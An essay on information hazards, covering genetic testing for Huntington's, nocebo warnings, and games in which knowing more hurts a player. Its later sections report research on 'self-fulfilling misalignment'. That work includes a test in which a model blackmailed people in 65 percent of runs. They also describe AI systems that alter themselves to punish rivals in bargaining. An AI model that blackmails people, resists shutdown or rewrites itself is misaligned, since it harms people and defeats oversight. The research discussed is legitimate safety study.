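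Nobody knows how much of this relatively good record is due to counseling, because the programs gave it to everyone. For example, *1993–2014* (Mandich, Lamp and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol at Genoa, dating from 1989, in which each applicant saw a geneticist, a psychologist and a neurologist. Such protocols may comfort people, and they may also give the most fragile applicants time to change their minds. Almqvist and colleagues found that events were more frequent among the unemployed and among people with a psychiatric history in the previous five years, so counselors at least know whom to look out for.

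Self-selection is a bigger problem. The people in these studies wanted to know, and in most places they are a small minority of those at risk. If the rest decline the test because they correctly foresee that they would take the news badly, we should expect good outcomes among those tested, and these outcomes would not carry over to someone who learned the result against their will.

### Staying hopeful by not looking

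Oster and colleagues offer a theory of why most people at risk do not take the test. In their model, which adapts one by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, people get some of their happiness from looking forward to the future. Until they take the test, they can believe what they like about their chances. But they have to make plans that fit that belief, so a wrong belief leads them to plan badly.

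Let p be the true probability of having the mutation. A healthy future with the right plans is worth 1 and a sick one with the right plans is worth 0. Someone who turns out to be sick after planning for health loses a further Ω. Looking forward to a future counts δ times as much as living it, where δ is at most 1. A person who skips the test and believes they are healthy can expect

δ + (1 − p) − pΩ.

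The first term is the pleasure of anticipating health, which they enjoy in full whatever the truth is. A person who takes the test, at a cost C, plans correctly but can look forward to health only if they really are healthy. They can expect

(1 + δ)(1 − p) − C.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of the test:

p(Ω − δ) − C.

For someone who turns out to be healthy, the test changes nothing, because they would have been cheerful and planned for health anyway. For someone who turns out to be sick, it prevents a loss of Ω from bad planning but causes a loss of δ in hope. Suppose p, the chance of being sick, is 0.5, Ω is 0.6 and δ is 0.5. The test is then worth only 0.05 before its cost, so even a small inconvenience could put the person off. If hope counted for nothing and mistaken plans were equally harmful either way, the same test would be worth 0.30. If δ is greater than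 Ω, the person should refuse the test even when it is free.

The formula holds only while the risk is low enough for full optimism to be worthwhile. Within that range, and if Ω is greater than δ, the test becomes more valuable as p rises. People in the study tended to test when new symptoms appeared, but those whose risk had fallen with age were no more eager to test than before. The model also fits a second set of data, in which 75 percent of people who noticed symptoms without having been tested went on to take the test, even though they could learn little from it by then. They had no hope left to protect, and a positive result was useful as proof, for instance in a disability claim.

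Doctors in the study examined the participants about every nine months and rated the signs of disease, but did not tell them the rating. The participants also estimated their own chance of having the mutation. Untested people whose signs the examiner considered unmistakable put their chance at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them said they had no chance of having it.

Untested people also made hopeful plans, and generally behaved like people who knew they did not have the mutation. People who knew they had it were about 5 percentage points more likely to retire in a given year than people who knew they did not, about 18 points more likely to make a major financial change, and more likely to change how they spent their free time. Even untested people whose symptoms put their risk above 90 percent largely behaved like those who knew they did not have the mutation, although they retired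 somewhat more often.

People with the mutation can expect about 50 healthy years, and those who don't know they have it may spend the last of those years working and saving for an old age they won't have. They may also put off taking a drug that a doctor can prescribe for the involuntary movements once the disease is acknowledged. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2012), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that knowing their lives will be shorter also changes how much people invest in education and health.

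None of this measures the size of the loss. It also assumes that uninformed carriers would want to do what informed carriers do, and some of the differences are hard to see as benefits. For example, carriers who knew their status were more likely to divorce, which could as easily be harm caused by knowing.

*Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) raises a more basic medical objection, which is that the disease can damage the parts of the brain a person needs to recognize their own symptoms. A patient who twitches but reports no risk may be unable to see the problem rather than wishing it away. Oster and colleagues had considered whether mental symptoms might confuse people, and replied that estimates also failed to rise among people with only mild signs. But the most striking numbers come from people with the most advanced signs, where the medical explanation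 is strongest. People with few symptoms were only mildly optimistic, putting their risk at about 40 percent when it was about 50.

Behaving like a healthy person is also weak evidence of self-deception, at least when the risk of having the disease is 50 percent. If retiring too early is as bad as retiring too late, someone with even odds loses nothing by planning for health. At 90 percent, planning for health makes sense without wishful thinking only if retiring too early is at least nine times as bad as retiring too late. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public which mistake they would rather make, and they were fairly evenly divided. The theory of protected hope is therefore most convincing as an explanation of why people refuse the test, since most of them give roughly that reason. It is less secure as an explanation of what they believe once they are ill.

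### The right not to know

Clinics generally leave the decision to the patient. Counselors aim to be non-directive, helping people think about the test without recommending it, and patients can withdraw at any stage. This practice is based on the idea of a right not to know, which means that a person may refuse information about their own body and others should not force it on them.

One argument for the right not to know is that choosing what to find out is part of running one's own life. Another is that someone who declines the test at 30 can still take it at 35, but can't unlearn the result after taking it. A third is that when doctors can't prevent the disease, the test has no medical benefit to offset the distress. Oster and colleagues reach a similar view using a model in which people who avoid the test aren't making a mistake. They warn against inadvertently revealing anyone's genetic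 status, since it may leave the person worse off.

The main objection to the right not to know also appeals to autonomy. Running one's own life means making decisions based on the facts that matter most, and few facts matter more to a decision about children, work or savings than whether one will be seriously ill at 45. On this view, a person who refuses the test gives up some control over their life. Their partner and children, who had no say in the refusal, may also be harmed by plans made without the result.

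This objection is too strong if the person understands the odds. Someone who knows they have a 50 percent risk, knows that a test exists and prefers to make plans that would work either way has taken the available facts into account. The objection has more force if the person's estimate becomes outdated. Someone may choose to live with a 50 percent risk and, ten years later, still think of it as 50 percent when it has risen to 95, a risk they never chose to live with. To remain untested without deceiving themselves, they would have to keep revising their estimate as symptoms appear or fail to appear.

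A right not to know is also difficult to use in practice, because a person must first know that there is something to find out. A doctor who asks a woman whether she would like to hear about a hereditary disease in her family has already told her most of what she might have preferred not to hear.

### A father's diagnosis and his daughter's risk

English judges faced this difficulty in the case of a woman known as ABC. Her father had killed her mother in 2007, and a court convicted him of manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Doctors later found that he had Huntington's disease. He refused to let them tell his daughter, who was pregnant, so they did not tell her. She found out about his diagnosis after her child was born, and later learned that she had the mutation too.

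ABC sued three health service trusts, arguing that they should have warned her in time to end the pregnancy. A judge threw out the claim in 2015, as UK Human Rights Blog's *No duty of care to disclose to pregnant daughter father’s genetic disease* (2015) reported, but it went to trial after an appeal. In 2020 Mrs Justice Yip held that the trust running the hospital owed ABC a duty. As the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *ABC v St George‘s Healthcare NHS Trust and others* explains, the trust had to weigh her interest in knowing her risk against her father's and the public's interests in medical confidentiality, and then act on the outcome.

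ABC still lost because she failed on both breach and causation, which Waller discusses as separate questions in *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020). The judge accepted that responsible doctors could have decided to stay silent, and was not persuaded that ABC would have had an abortion. PHG Foundation's *After ABC v St George's* (2020) stresses that the new duty is narrow. It applies only where the professionals have a close relationship with the person at risk, and it requires less of them than their existing professional guidance does.

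The doctors in this case had knowledge that was dangerous mainly to someone else, and they could not ask her whether she wanted it. Not telling her protected whatever hope she had, but it also took away a choice she had little time left to make. The judgment requires doctors to consider both effects but does not specify which should take priority.

The same problem can arise inside a family with no doctor involved. A grandchild of someone with Huntington's has a 25 percent risk, because the parent in between has a 50 percent chance of carrying the mutation and, if they do, a 50 percent chance of passing it on. If the grandchild tests positive, that parent must have the mutation too, and may have spent years avoiding that news. The grandchild can keep the result secret, but retiring early or suddenly deciding against having children could give it away. Families can agree more easily on who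 will be told what before anyone takes the test, because raising the question then doesn't hint at a result.

### What a treatment would change

If there were an effective treatment that had to start early, people who didn't know their status would lose healthy years as well as the chance to plan well. In the model, Ω would rise. A positive result would also be less bleak, so people would have less hope to lose. Testing rates for other genetic diseases loosely fit this prediction. Oster and colleagues cite figures showing that, among people with a family history, around 60 percent take the test for breast and ovarian cancer genes and 40 percent take the one for colon cancer, and screening or surgery can help with both. But these diseases differ from Huntington's in other ways, and some people decline even useful results. In a study by Rebecca Thornton in Malawi, 20 percent of people did not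 collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to.

The most advanced candidate treatment for Huntington's is AMT-130, a gene therapy from uniQure. Surgeons deliver it directly into the brain in a harmless virus, and it is meant to reduce how much protein the faulty gene makes. In September, uniQure (2026) reported results for patients on the high dose. After three years, the disease had progressed 80 percent more slowly in 15 of them than in similar untreated people, on a scale that combines several measures of the illness. After four years, progression was 44 percent slower in 12 patients, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.144). On a separate measure of everyday abilities, decline was still 61 percent slower.

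The comparison group came from Enroll-HD, a large study that observes people with the disease without treating them, and by the fourth year 53 percent of its data were missing. The company says the people who dropped out had been getting worse faster, which would make the drug look less effective than it is. That may be right, but a comparison that depends so much on who stayed in another study can't establish how effective the drug is. The treatment also carries risks. Five participants had serious inflammation of the nervous system, though all of them recovered.

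The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted uniQure's application for its gene therapy AMT-130 and aims to decide by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. The agency has not approved the therapy or concluded that it works. uniQure is preparing a further trial with about 200 participants, around two-thirds of whom will receive the therapy.

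Even if AMT-130 were approved, healthy people at risk would not immediately have a medical reason to take the test. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* explains that the first trials enrolled people in the early stages of the disease. Those trials can't show whether someone with the mutation but no symptoms would benefit from brain surgery. If later trials showed that treatment worked best before symptoms began, people would have to take the test while they still felt well, when most now prefer not to know.

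## Warnings that cause what they warn of

Some medical warnings help to cause what they describe, unlike a Huntington's test. A patient told that a pill can cause headaches becomes more likely to get one, even if the pill is a dummy. This is a nocebo effect, a symptom caused by expecting it. It is the counterpart of the placebo effect, in which people feel better because they expect to. *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity*, a review of muscle problems in people taking cholesterol drugs, dates the term "nocebo" to 1961 and notes that researchers understand the nocebo effect less well than the placebo effect.

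### How an expectation becomes a symptom

Haas, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials*, list three proposed causes of such events. The first is expectation, as when an injection hurts more because someone said it would. The second is anxiety, which can cause headaches and upset stomachs. The third is relabeling. Most people have aches or feel tired now and then, and someone who has just started a pill tends to blame it.

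Relabeling, or blaming a pill for aches that would have occurred anyway, need not add any symptoms. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) treats it as an alternative explanation to the nocebo effect, in which the act of taking a tablet causes genuine side effects. The difference matters to patients because stopping the pill relieves nocebo headaches but not relabeled ones. To tell the two apart, researchers have to know how people feel when they take nothing. Even then the distinction is unclear, because people watching for aches will notice some they would otherwise have missed.

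A warning can be entirely true and still cause the symptom it warns of, which makes it a direct information hazard. Good's theorem doesn't apply to it because hearing the warning changes the chance of the symptom, which is a case of act-state dependence. As with the dying mother's letter, researchers can measure the harm by varying only the news, here by giving the same drug to two groups of people and warning only one of them.

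### The men who heard nothing

*Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007), by Mondaini and colleagues, describes a trial of this kind. Finasteride treats an enlarged prostate and can cause sexual problems. The researchers recruited 120 sexually active men with the condition who had good erections according to a standard questionnaire. They gave all of them the drug for a year under the name "X compound". They told a randomly chosen half that the drug might cause erectile dysfunction, lower desire and problems with ejaculation, "but these are uncommon". They told the other half nothing about sexual side effects.

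Among the 107 men who finished, 43.6 percent of those who had heard the warning reported at least one sexual side effect, compared with 15.3 percent of those who had not. Erectile dysfunction affected 30.9 percent of the warned men and 9.6 percent of the others, and loss of desire affected 23.6 and 7.7 percent. Problems with ejaculation affected 16.3 and 5.7 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

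Chance alone decided which men heard the warning, so the difference is hard to explain by anything else. The size of the difference is less certain, because with so few men the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 45 percentage points. The men also reported their own symptoms, so the warning may have made some of them more likely to notice or admit to a problem they would have had anyway.

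The trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how many of the side effects in the unwarned men came from the drug. *Sexual dysfunction associated with 5α-reductase inhibitors in the treatment of androgenetic alopecia*, a review of finasteride and similar drugs for hair loss, gives some idea. In two trials lasting a year each, 1.4 percent of men on finasteride had erectile dysfunction, compared with 0.9 percent on placebo. The gap for loss of desire was similarly small, at 1.9 percent compared with 1.3 percent. But those men took a fifth of the dose and had a different condition, so the drug may well cause more of these side effects in men with prostate trouble.

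### Statins, placebos and empty bottles

Statins help prevent heart attacks and strokes by lowering cholesterol. Most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. Yet in placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants, people on statins reported no more symptoms than people on placebo. The SAMSON trial, first reported in 2020, was designed to explain this discrepancy. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) gives the full account.

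The researchers recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each person received 12 bottles to use one a month, in random order. Four bottles held a statin, four held identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Every day they used a phone app to rate their symptoms from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable), and they could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

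The average symptom score was 16.3 in statin months, 15.4 in placebo months and 8.0 in months without tablets. Taking a statin therefore raised the score by 8.3 points, and taking a placebo raised it by 7.4, about 90 percent as much. Twenty-three of the 60 participants stopped at least one placebo month early because they could not tolerate the symptoms, compared with 26 who stopped a statin month early.

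Unlike StatinWISE, a similar trial, SAMSON included months when participants received empty bottles and took no tablets. Both trials found nearly equal symptoms on statins and placebo, but StatinWISE's participants might simply have ached all the time. Some SAMSON participants did too, but on average they felt much better when they took nothing, which relabeling existing aches as side effects can't explain alone.

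The researchers had planned to calculate the placebo share for each patient and then average the results. This failed because some patients felt no worse on statins than on nothing, so their shares had to be divided by numbers close to zero. The result was a meaningless 2.2, with a margin of error from −62 to 67. On a statistician's advice, the researchers instead pooled all the patients' scores before calculating the share. The three monthly averages support the same conclusion without any ratio, which matters because a change of method after the fact is usually a reason for suspicion.

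SAMSON tested one statin at one dose, and only in people whose symptoms had come on quickly, so it can't rule out slower side effects. It also can't rule out a real reaction in a few individuals. One participant withdrew after extreme symptoms in two of three statin months. Participants also knew when a bottle was empty, and some may have reported milder symptoms in those months because they expected to feel well.

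SAMSON's bigger limitation as evidence about warnings is that it didn't randomly assign anyone to hear one. The participants already believed that statins made them ill, and the trial can't show whether that belief came from a leaflet, a newspaper or their own experience of symptoms. But Howard and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which people on statins reported extra symptoms only once they knew they were taking the drug.

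Patients can't reliably test such a belief on their own by stopping the tablets, seeing whether the symptoms go away, and then restarting. They tend to stop when they feel worst and would probably improve anyway, and to restart when they feel well and are likely to get worse. A fixed timetable would remove that bias but not the nocebo effect. In SAMSON, symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50 percent of the occasions when people stopped a statin, and on 60 percent of the occasions when they stopped a placebo. Quick relief is therefore not evidence that the drug caused the symptoms. To find out whether it did, the patient needs someone else to supply matching placebo tablets and keep the order secret.

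### Headaches after an injection of salt water

Trials of COVID-19 vaccines gave researchers a far larger group of people who had been given a placebo. Haas and colleagues combined 12 trials with 45,380 participants, in which the placebo was an injection of salt water. They separately counted local reactions, such as a sore arm, and systemic ones, such as headache and fatigue, in the week or so after each dose.

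| Reaction | Placebo group | Vaccine group | Placebo rate as a share of vaccine rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic, first dose | 35.2% | 46.3% | 76.0% |
| Systemic, second dose | 31.8% | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Local, first dose | 16.2% | 66.7% | 24.3% |
| Local, second dose | 11.8% | 72.8% | 16.2% |

Haas and colleagues conclude from the last column that nocebo responses accounted for 76 percent of systemic reactions after the first dose and about 52 percent after the second. The data don't support that conclusion if a nocebo response means a symptom caused by expectation. Many people have a headache in any given week, and the analysis did not include a group that received no injection. A needle can also make an arm sore, whatever the person expects.

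SAMSON shows how large the error could be. Dividing its placebo score by its statin score in the same way gives 94 percent. But patients scored about half as high in months without tablets as in placebo months, and the part of the placebo score that came from taking a dummy tablet was only 45 percent of the statin score. The proportions may be quite different for vaccines, but the 76 percent is better read as an upper limit on the nocebo share in the vaccine trials, because it also includes symptoms people would have had anyway.

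The comparison shows that most people who had a headache or felt tired after a first dose would probably have done so after salt water too. It doesn't show this for every symptom. Fever, which a thermometer can check, affected 0.3 percent of the placebo group after the second dose and 18 percent of the vaccine group. The results also varied widely between trials, perhaps because researchers used different symptom checklists and participants had different chances of getting the real vaccine. People at a public clinic know the injection is real, so they may expect more side effects than volunteers who could be getting salt water.

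### What should the doctor say?

A doctor who prescribes finasteride owes the patient the truth about its side effects, even though hearing it may harm him. Withholding the warning can also harm him. In one trial, about one in seven of the men who were not warned about sexual side effects still reported sexual problems, and they had no reason to suspect the drug. A man in that position might blame his age or his marriage and keep taking it. He also can't decide whether the treatment is worth the risk. Outside a trial, he may come across the warning anyway in the leaflet that comes with the drug.

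These are strong reasons for full disclosure, which Haas and colleagues regard as an ethical necessity. The objection is the 28-point gap in the finasteride trial. If that figure is anywhere near right, a routine sentence from the doctor caused sexual problems in a larger share of men than the drug did in men who had not heard it.

Full disclosure also raises the question of which number is the true one. The men heard that sexual problems were "uncommon", and then nearly half of them had one. By giving the forecast, the researchers made it wrong. Write r(q) for the share of patients who get a symptom after hearing that a share q of patients will. The forecast is accurate only if

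r(q) = q.

Suppose that 15 percent of patients would get the symptom even if they heard that nobody does, and that every 10 points of forecast risk add 5 points of actual risk. A forecast of q then produces an actual risk of r(q) = 0.15 + 0.5q. If a doctor forecasts 15 percent, 22.5 percent of patients will get the symptom. The only accurate forecast is 30 percent, and the forecast itself causes half of those cases. These numbers are invented, and real patients may respond more to a doctor's tone than to a figure, but the example shows that a forecast can be honest, accurate and harmful. The doctor could instead report what happened to other people, such as how many had the symptom on the drug and how many on placebo, which stays true however the patient reacts.

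Another approach is to frame the same facts positively, by telling patients that 90 percent of people have no trouble rather than that 10 percent do. Haas and colleagues cite several experiments on this, including one with flu vaccination, and judge that it may reduce both anxiety and nocebo responses, though they want more research. The benefit may be modest, since the finasteride warning already contained the reassuring word "uncommon" and still did harm. Positive framing also offers little when a reaction is common, because few patients will be comforted to hear that "39 percent of people feel fine after the second dose".

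The moral objection is that the doctor picks the wording for its effect. A patient who hears only about the 90 percent may accept a treatment they would have refused had they also heard about the 10. Giving both figures, with the favorable one first, mostly answers this objection but probably reduces the benefit.

A doctor can also tell patients about the nocebo effect itself. In a small pilot study that Haas and colleagues cite, doctors gave the usual warnings to patients with gut disorders who were starting an antidepressant, but added that people on placebo had reported similar side effects, probably out of worry. The patients then had fewer side effects. SAMSON offers some indirect support. Its staff went through each participant's results with them, and six months after the trial half of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had earlier stopped tablets because they felt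 so ill. SAMSON had no comparison group that went without the explanation, so some of them might have gone back to statins anyway.

Haas and colleagues think such information is unlikely to do harm, but they don't discuss the risk that a patient will dismiss a real reaction as nerves. The explanation is also true only of some symptoms. A nurse could honestly say that many people get headaches after an injection of salt water, but not that they get fevers. A patient may also hear the explanation as an accusation of imagining things, but the participants in SAMSON who felt ill on placebo really did feel ill.

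The remaining option is to ask patients beforehand how much they want to hear. The doctor might explain that some people get mild side effects partly from hearing about them, and offer to leave those out. The patient then chooses whether to hear about them, as under the right not to know, and nobody deceives them. None of the three studies tested this, so the case for it rests on argument alone. As with hereditary disease, though, the offer itself hints that there is something to know. An anxious patient may imagine worse side effects than those on the list, and may well look the list up later.

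A doctor's offer not to mention side effects could cover only minor symptoms. Statins can very rarely cause a dangerous breakdown of muscle, and a patient who doesn't know the signs may not get help in time. When deciding what to disclose, what the patient could do with the information seems a better guide than how frightening it is. If the patient would need to act on a symptom, the doctor should describe it plainly, even if the warning causes a nocebo effect. Patients have less use for warnings about vague complaints that are nearly as common on placebo, so they lose least from careful wording or an agreed silence about those.

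### Training text about misbehaving machines

Some researchers suspect that predictions can have a similar effect on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it to behave as an assistant. Some of that text includes predictions that AI systems will deceive people or resist being shut down. In 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that such text may make models more likely to do these things, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the idea "pretty hypothetical".

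*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings can cause what they warn of by training four small models from scratch on different text. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations, divided into two sets. The documents added to the training text covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second.

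| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped a great deal, while extra bad ones had little effect. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on the extra bad examples even did better than the ordinary one.

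OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the result with a larger model and the same documents. The effect appeared on similar questions, but after training in reasoning it did not carry over to realistic conversations or tasks. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, by contrast, documents about its model's principles, together with stories of admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65 to 19 percent. Euronews (2026) reports that the company blamed the original blackmail on internet text about evil AI, but reducing it with good stories doesn't prove that bad ones caused it. Later training can also undo much of what a model learns from such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model to follow a fictional trading charter, which it did 90 percent of the time. This fell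 to 13 percent when 2 percent of the later training examples favored profit instead.

The comparison with patients is limited because a developer can choose a model's training text, while a doctor can't control what a patient has already read. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues on these grounds that if the problem proves serious, companies should clean their data, and writers need not stop discussing the danger. The harm also falls on different people, since a patient who believes a warning gets the headache, while a model that learns blackmail from a story harms the people it blackmails.

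## Games in which the better-informed player does worse

A medical warning acts on the patient who hears it. In a game, where each player's result depends on what the others choose, information can also hurt a player by changing what the other players do, even if the player reasons well and has no emotional reaction to it.

Wheeler uses an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne. A fair coin puts two players, here called Ruth and Colin, in one of two states. Ruth picks a row and Colin picks a column at the same time. Osborne's payoffs contain a small number, ε, which we set to 0.1. Each cell gives Ruth's payoff first and Colin's second.

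| State | Ruth's choice | Colin plays L | Colin plays M | Colin plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| 1 | B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Ruth's payoffs are the same in both states, so she has no direct interest in the coin. T gives her 1 whatever Colin plays. B gives her 2 if Colin plays L and 0 otherwise.

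Suppose first that neither of them knows the state. If Ruth plays T, L gives Colin 0.2, while M and R each give him an even chance of 0.3 or nothing, an average of 0.15. If she plays B, L gives him 2, while M and R each average 1.5. So L is his best choice whatever she does. Ruth can work this out, so she plays B, and they get 2 each.

Now suppose Colin has learned the state and Ruth knows that he has. In state 1, R gives him more than L whatever Ruth does (0.3 rather than 0.2, or 3 rather than 2). In state 2, M gives him more than L by the same amounts. Ruth doesn't know whether he will play R or M, but she knows he won't play L, so she protects herself by playing T. She gets 1 and he gets 0.3.

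Colin can't restore the old result by promising to play L, because Ruth knows that if she played B, he would get 3 by breaking his promise and only 2 by keeping it.

If Ruth's choice were fixed, learning the state would raise Colin's payoff, from 2 to 3 if she plays B and from 0.2 to 0.3 if she plays T. Learning it hurts him because Ruth then switches from B to T, which lowers his payoff from 3 to 0.3. Since her choice depends on whether he learns the state, this is a case of act-state dependence, and Good's theorem doesn't apply.

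### Would secret knowledge be safe?

Osborne comments, in a passage Wheeler quotes, that a player with more information may be worse off if "the other players know that she has more information". The condition matters because Colin's payoff depends both on whether he knows the state and on whether Ruth thinks he does.

| | Ruth thinks Colin doesn't know | Ruth thinks Colin knows |
|---|---|---|
| Colin doesn't know | 2 | 0.2 |
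| Colin knows | 3 | 0.3 |

Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* covers the case where Colin knows the state and Ruth wrongly believes he doesn't. Ruth plays B, Colin picks whichever of M and R is right, and he gets 3 while she gets 0, so secret knowledge is better for him than ignorance. Colin does worst when he doesn't know the state but Ruth suspects that he does, much as a woman in the witch hunts could suffer for knowledge she didn't have.

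Ruth need not be certain whether Colin knows the state. If she assigns probability q to his knowing it, B is worth 2(1 − q) to her and T is still worth 1, so she switches to T only when q is above one half. A suspicion weaker than that does Colin no harm. Looking can be worthwhile for him even if he might be caught. If Ruth will catch him with probability r and will otherwise suspect nothing, a look is worth 3(1 − r) + 0.3r, which is more than 2 as long as r is below about 37 percent.

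But if Ruth knows that Colin could have looked without her seeing, she should assume he did, because looking improves his payoff whatever she plays. She then plays T, and Colin does worse because he had the chance to look, whether or not he took it. He would give up as much as 1.7 of his payoff for a way to prove that he couldn't have looked.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of describing such examples. Between the game in which Colin is ignorant and the one in which he is informed, Ruth's knowledge about Colin changes along with Colin's own information. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game. There, a player who gets more information can't be worse off in equilibrium if everyone else's information stays the same. On this analysis, Colin does worse because of something Ruth learns.

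Colin can't expect secrecy to work twice, because he would never play M or R without the information, so once Ruth sees his move she knows he had it. Liu also finds games with vague probabilities in which information hurts a player even when nobody else knows he has it. The harm in those games comes from dilation, as in the urn example.

Used-car dealers are in something like Colin's position. In George Akerlof's account, which Wheeler summarizes, customers can't tell a good car from a bad one but know that the dealer can. They won't offer a good car's price because they are afraid of getting a bad car, so the dealer can't sell good cars for what they are worth. Dealers have responded by certifying cars and backing the certificates with warranties, which tells customers what the dealers know. Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also help.

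### Why the player cannot just ignore it

Savage argued that free information does no harm because a person can ignore it. In a game, that argument holds only if the other players also believe that the person will ignore it.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product. Each decides how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If neither firm sees the other's decision before choosing, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

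Now suppose one firm goes first and the other sees how much it has produced. The first firm produces 6. The second does best by producing 3, which brings the price to 3, so the first earns 18 and the second earns 9. The only change to the rules is that the second firm knows more before it decides.

If the second firm ignored what it saw and made its usual 4 units, the price would fall to 2. The first firm would earn 12, less than it earned before expanding. But the second firm would earn 8 when it could have had 9. The first firm expects it to choose the 9, so the threat to ignore the information fails.

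Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change to what the players can observe would leave a player with less information but a higher payoff, provided nothing restricts which changes are possible. In some games, all the players can gain if they all know less. The proof shows only that such changes exist, and the players may have no practical way to make them.

Two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss are a large class of exceptions. In these games, extra information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff, because the player can guarantee the old payoff by playing as before, whatever the opponent does. Colin has no such guarantee. He and Ruth both benefit from his ignorance, and they lose that benefit when she can no longer count on him to play L.

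### Blindfolds and unread threats

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, a draw (both swerve) 0, and a crash −10. A driver who is sure the other will go straight should swerve, since −1 is better than −10. So a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it go. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Chicken Is a Madman's Game" (1991) describes a version by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. The driver who can show that he is unable to back up is more likely to get his way.

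In chicken, the second driver loses because he sees the first driver throw her steering wheel out of the car. If he had put on a blindfold beforehand and set off straight ahead, he couldn't have reacted when she threw it. Knowing this, she would have gained nothing by throwing the wheel away, and would have needed it to swerve, because only she could see.

A blindfold that the opponent doesn't know about is worse than useless. Schelling (1980) observes that a threat can't work if it never reaches its target, but that someone may still make the threat, wrongly believe it was received, get no response and then have to carry it out, which harms both sides. The blindfolded driver therefore has to make sure his opponent knows he can't see, whereas Colin wants to hide what he knows.

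Schelling gives several examples of people who make themselves hard to threaten. Soldiers sent to control a riot do better if they are strangers to the town, and they should avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so the crowd can see that no message is getting through. A witness in custody is hard to intimidate into lying if nobody can get instructions to the cell. A motorist who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic may seem merely stupid, while one who plainly saw the signal and ignored it gets a ticket.

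The secret ballot protects voters by hiding their votes from anyone who threatens them. Because voters can't prove how they voted, they have nothing to offer a vote buyer, and a bully can't tell whether they obeyed. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to show their ballots, a bully could demand that they do so.

None of this directly helps someone who has already read the threat. Schelling remarks that "no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something". But a person can still hand the decision to someone else. One of Schelling's examples is a firm that passes its debts to a collection agency, partly so that debtors can no longer reach the firm with pleas or threats. The firm may know all about a debtor's troubles, but the debtor can no longer use that knowledge to influence it. The firm must really give up the decision, because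 a debtor who thinks the firm can overrule the agency will keep pleading.

### The race to commit before thinking

If a player yields because it sees a rival's commitment, each player has a reason to commit before looking. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what might then happen among "consequentialists", its term for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

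With the payoffs above, committing blindly can be a calculated choice. Suppose there is a chance s that the rival has already committed to going straight. If not, there is a chance k that the rival will do so while our driver is checking. A rival who hasn't yet committed gives way to anyone who has. Committing without checking is worth

(1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s.

Checking first avoids any crash, but our driver loses if the rival has committed already or does so in the meantime. It is worth

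1 − 2[s + (1 − s)k].

If s is 0.1 and k is 0.8, committing blindly is worth −0.1 and checking first is worth −0.64, so a sensible driver commits at once. If both drivers reason this way at the same moment, both commit and get −10.

Kokotajlo adds that the player who moves "first" is the one who chooses without having learned about the other, even if that player chooses later by the clock. An agent that predicts its rival's choice by reasoning alone is in the same position as one that has watched the rival choose. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought much, when they are most likely to choose a bad commitment.

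In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AI systems each think about bargaining for a while and then alter themselves to always resist and punish bullies. Years later they meet and discover that they define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

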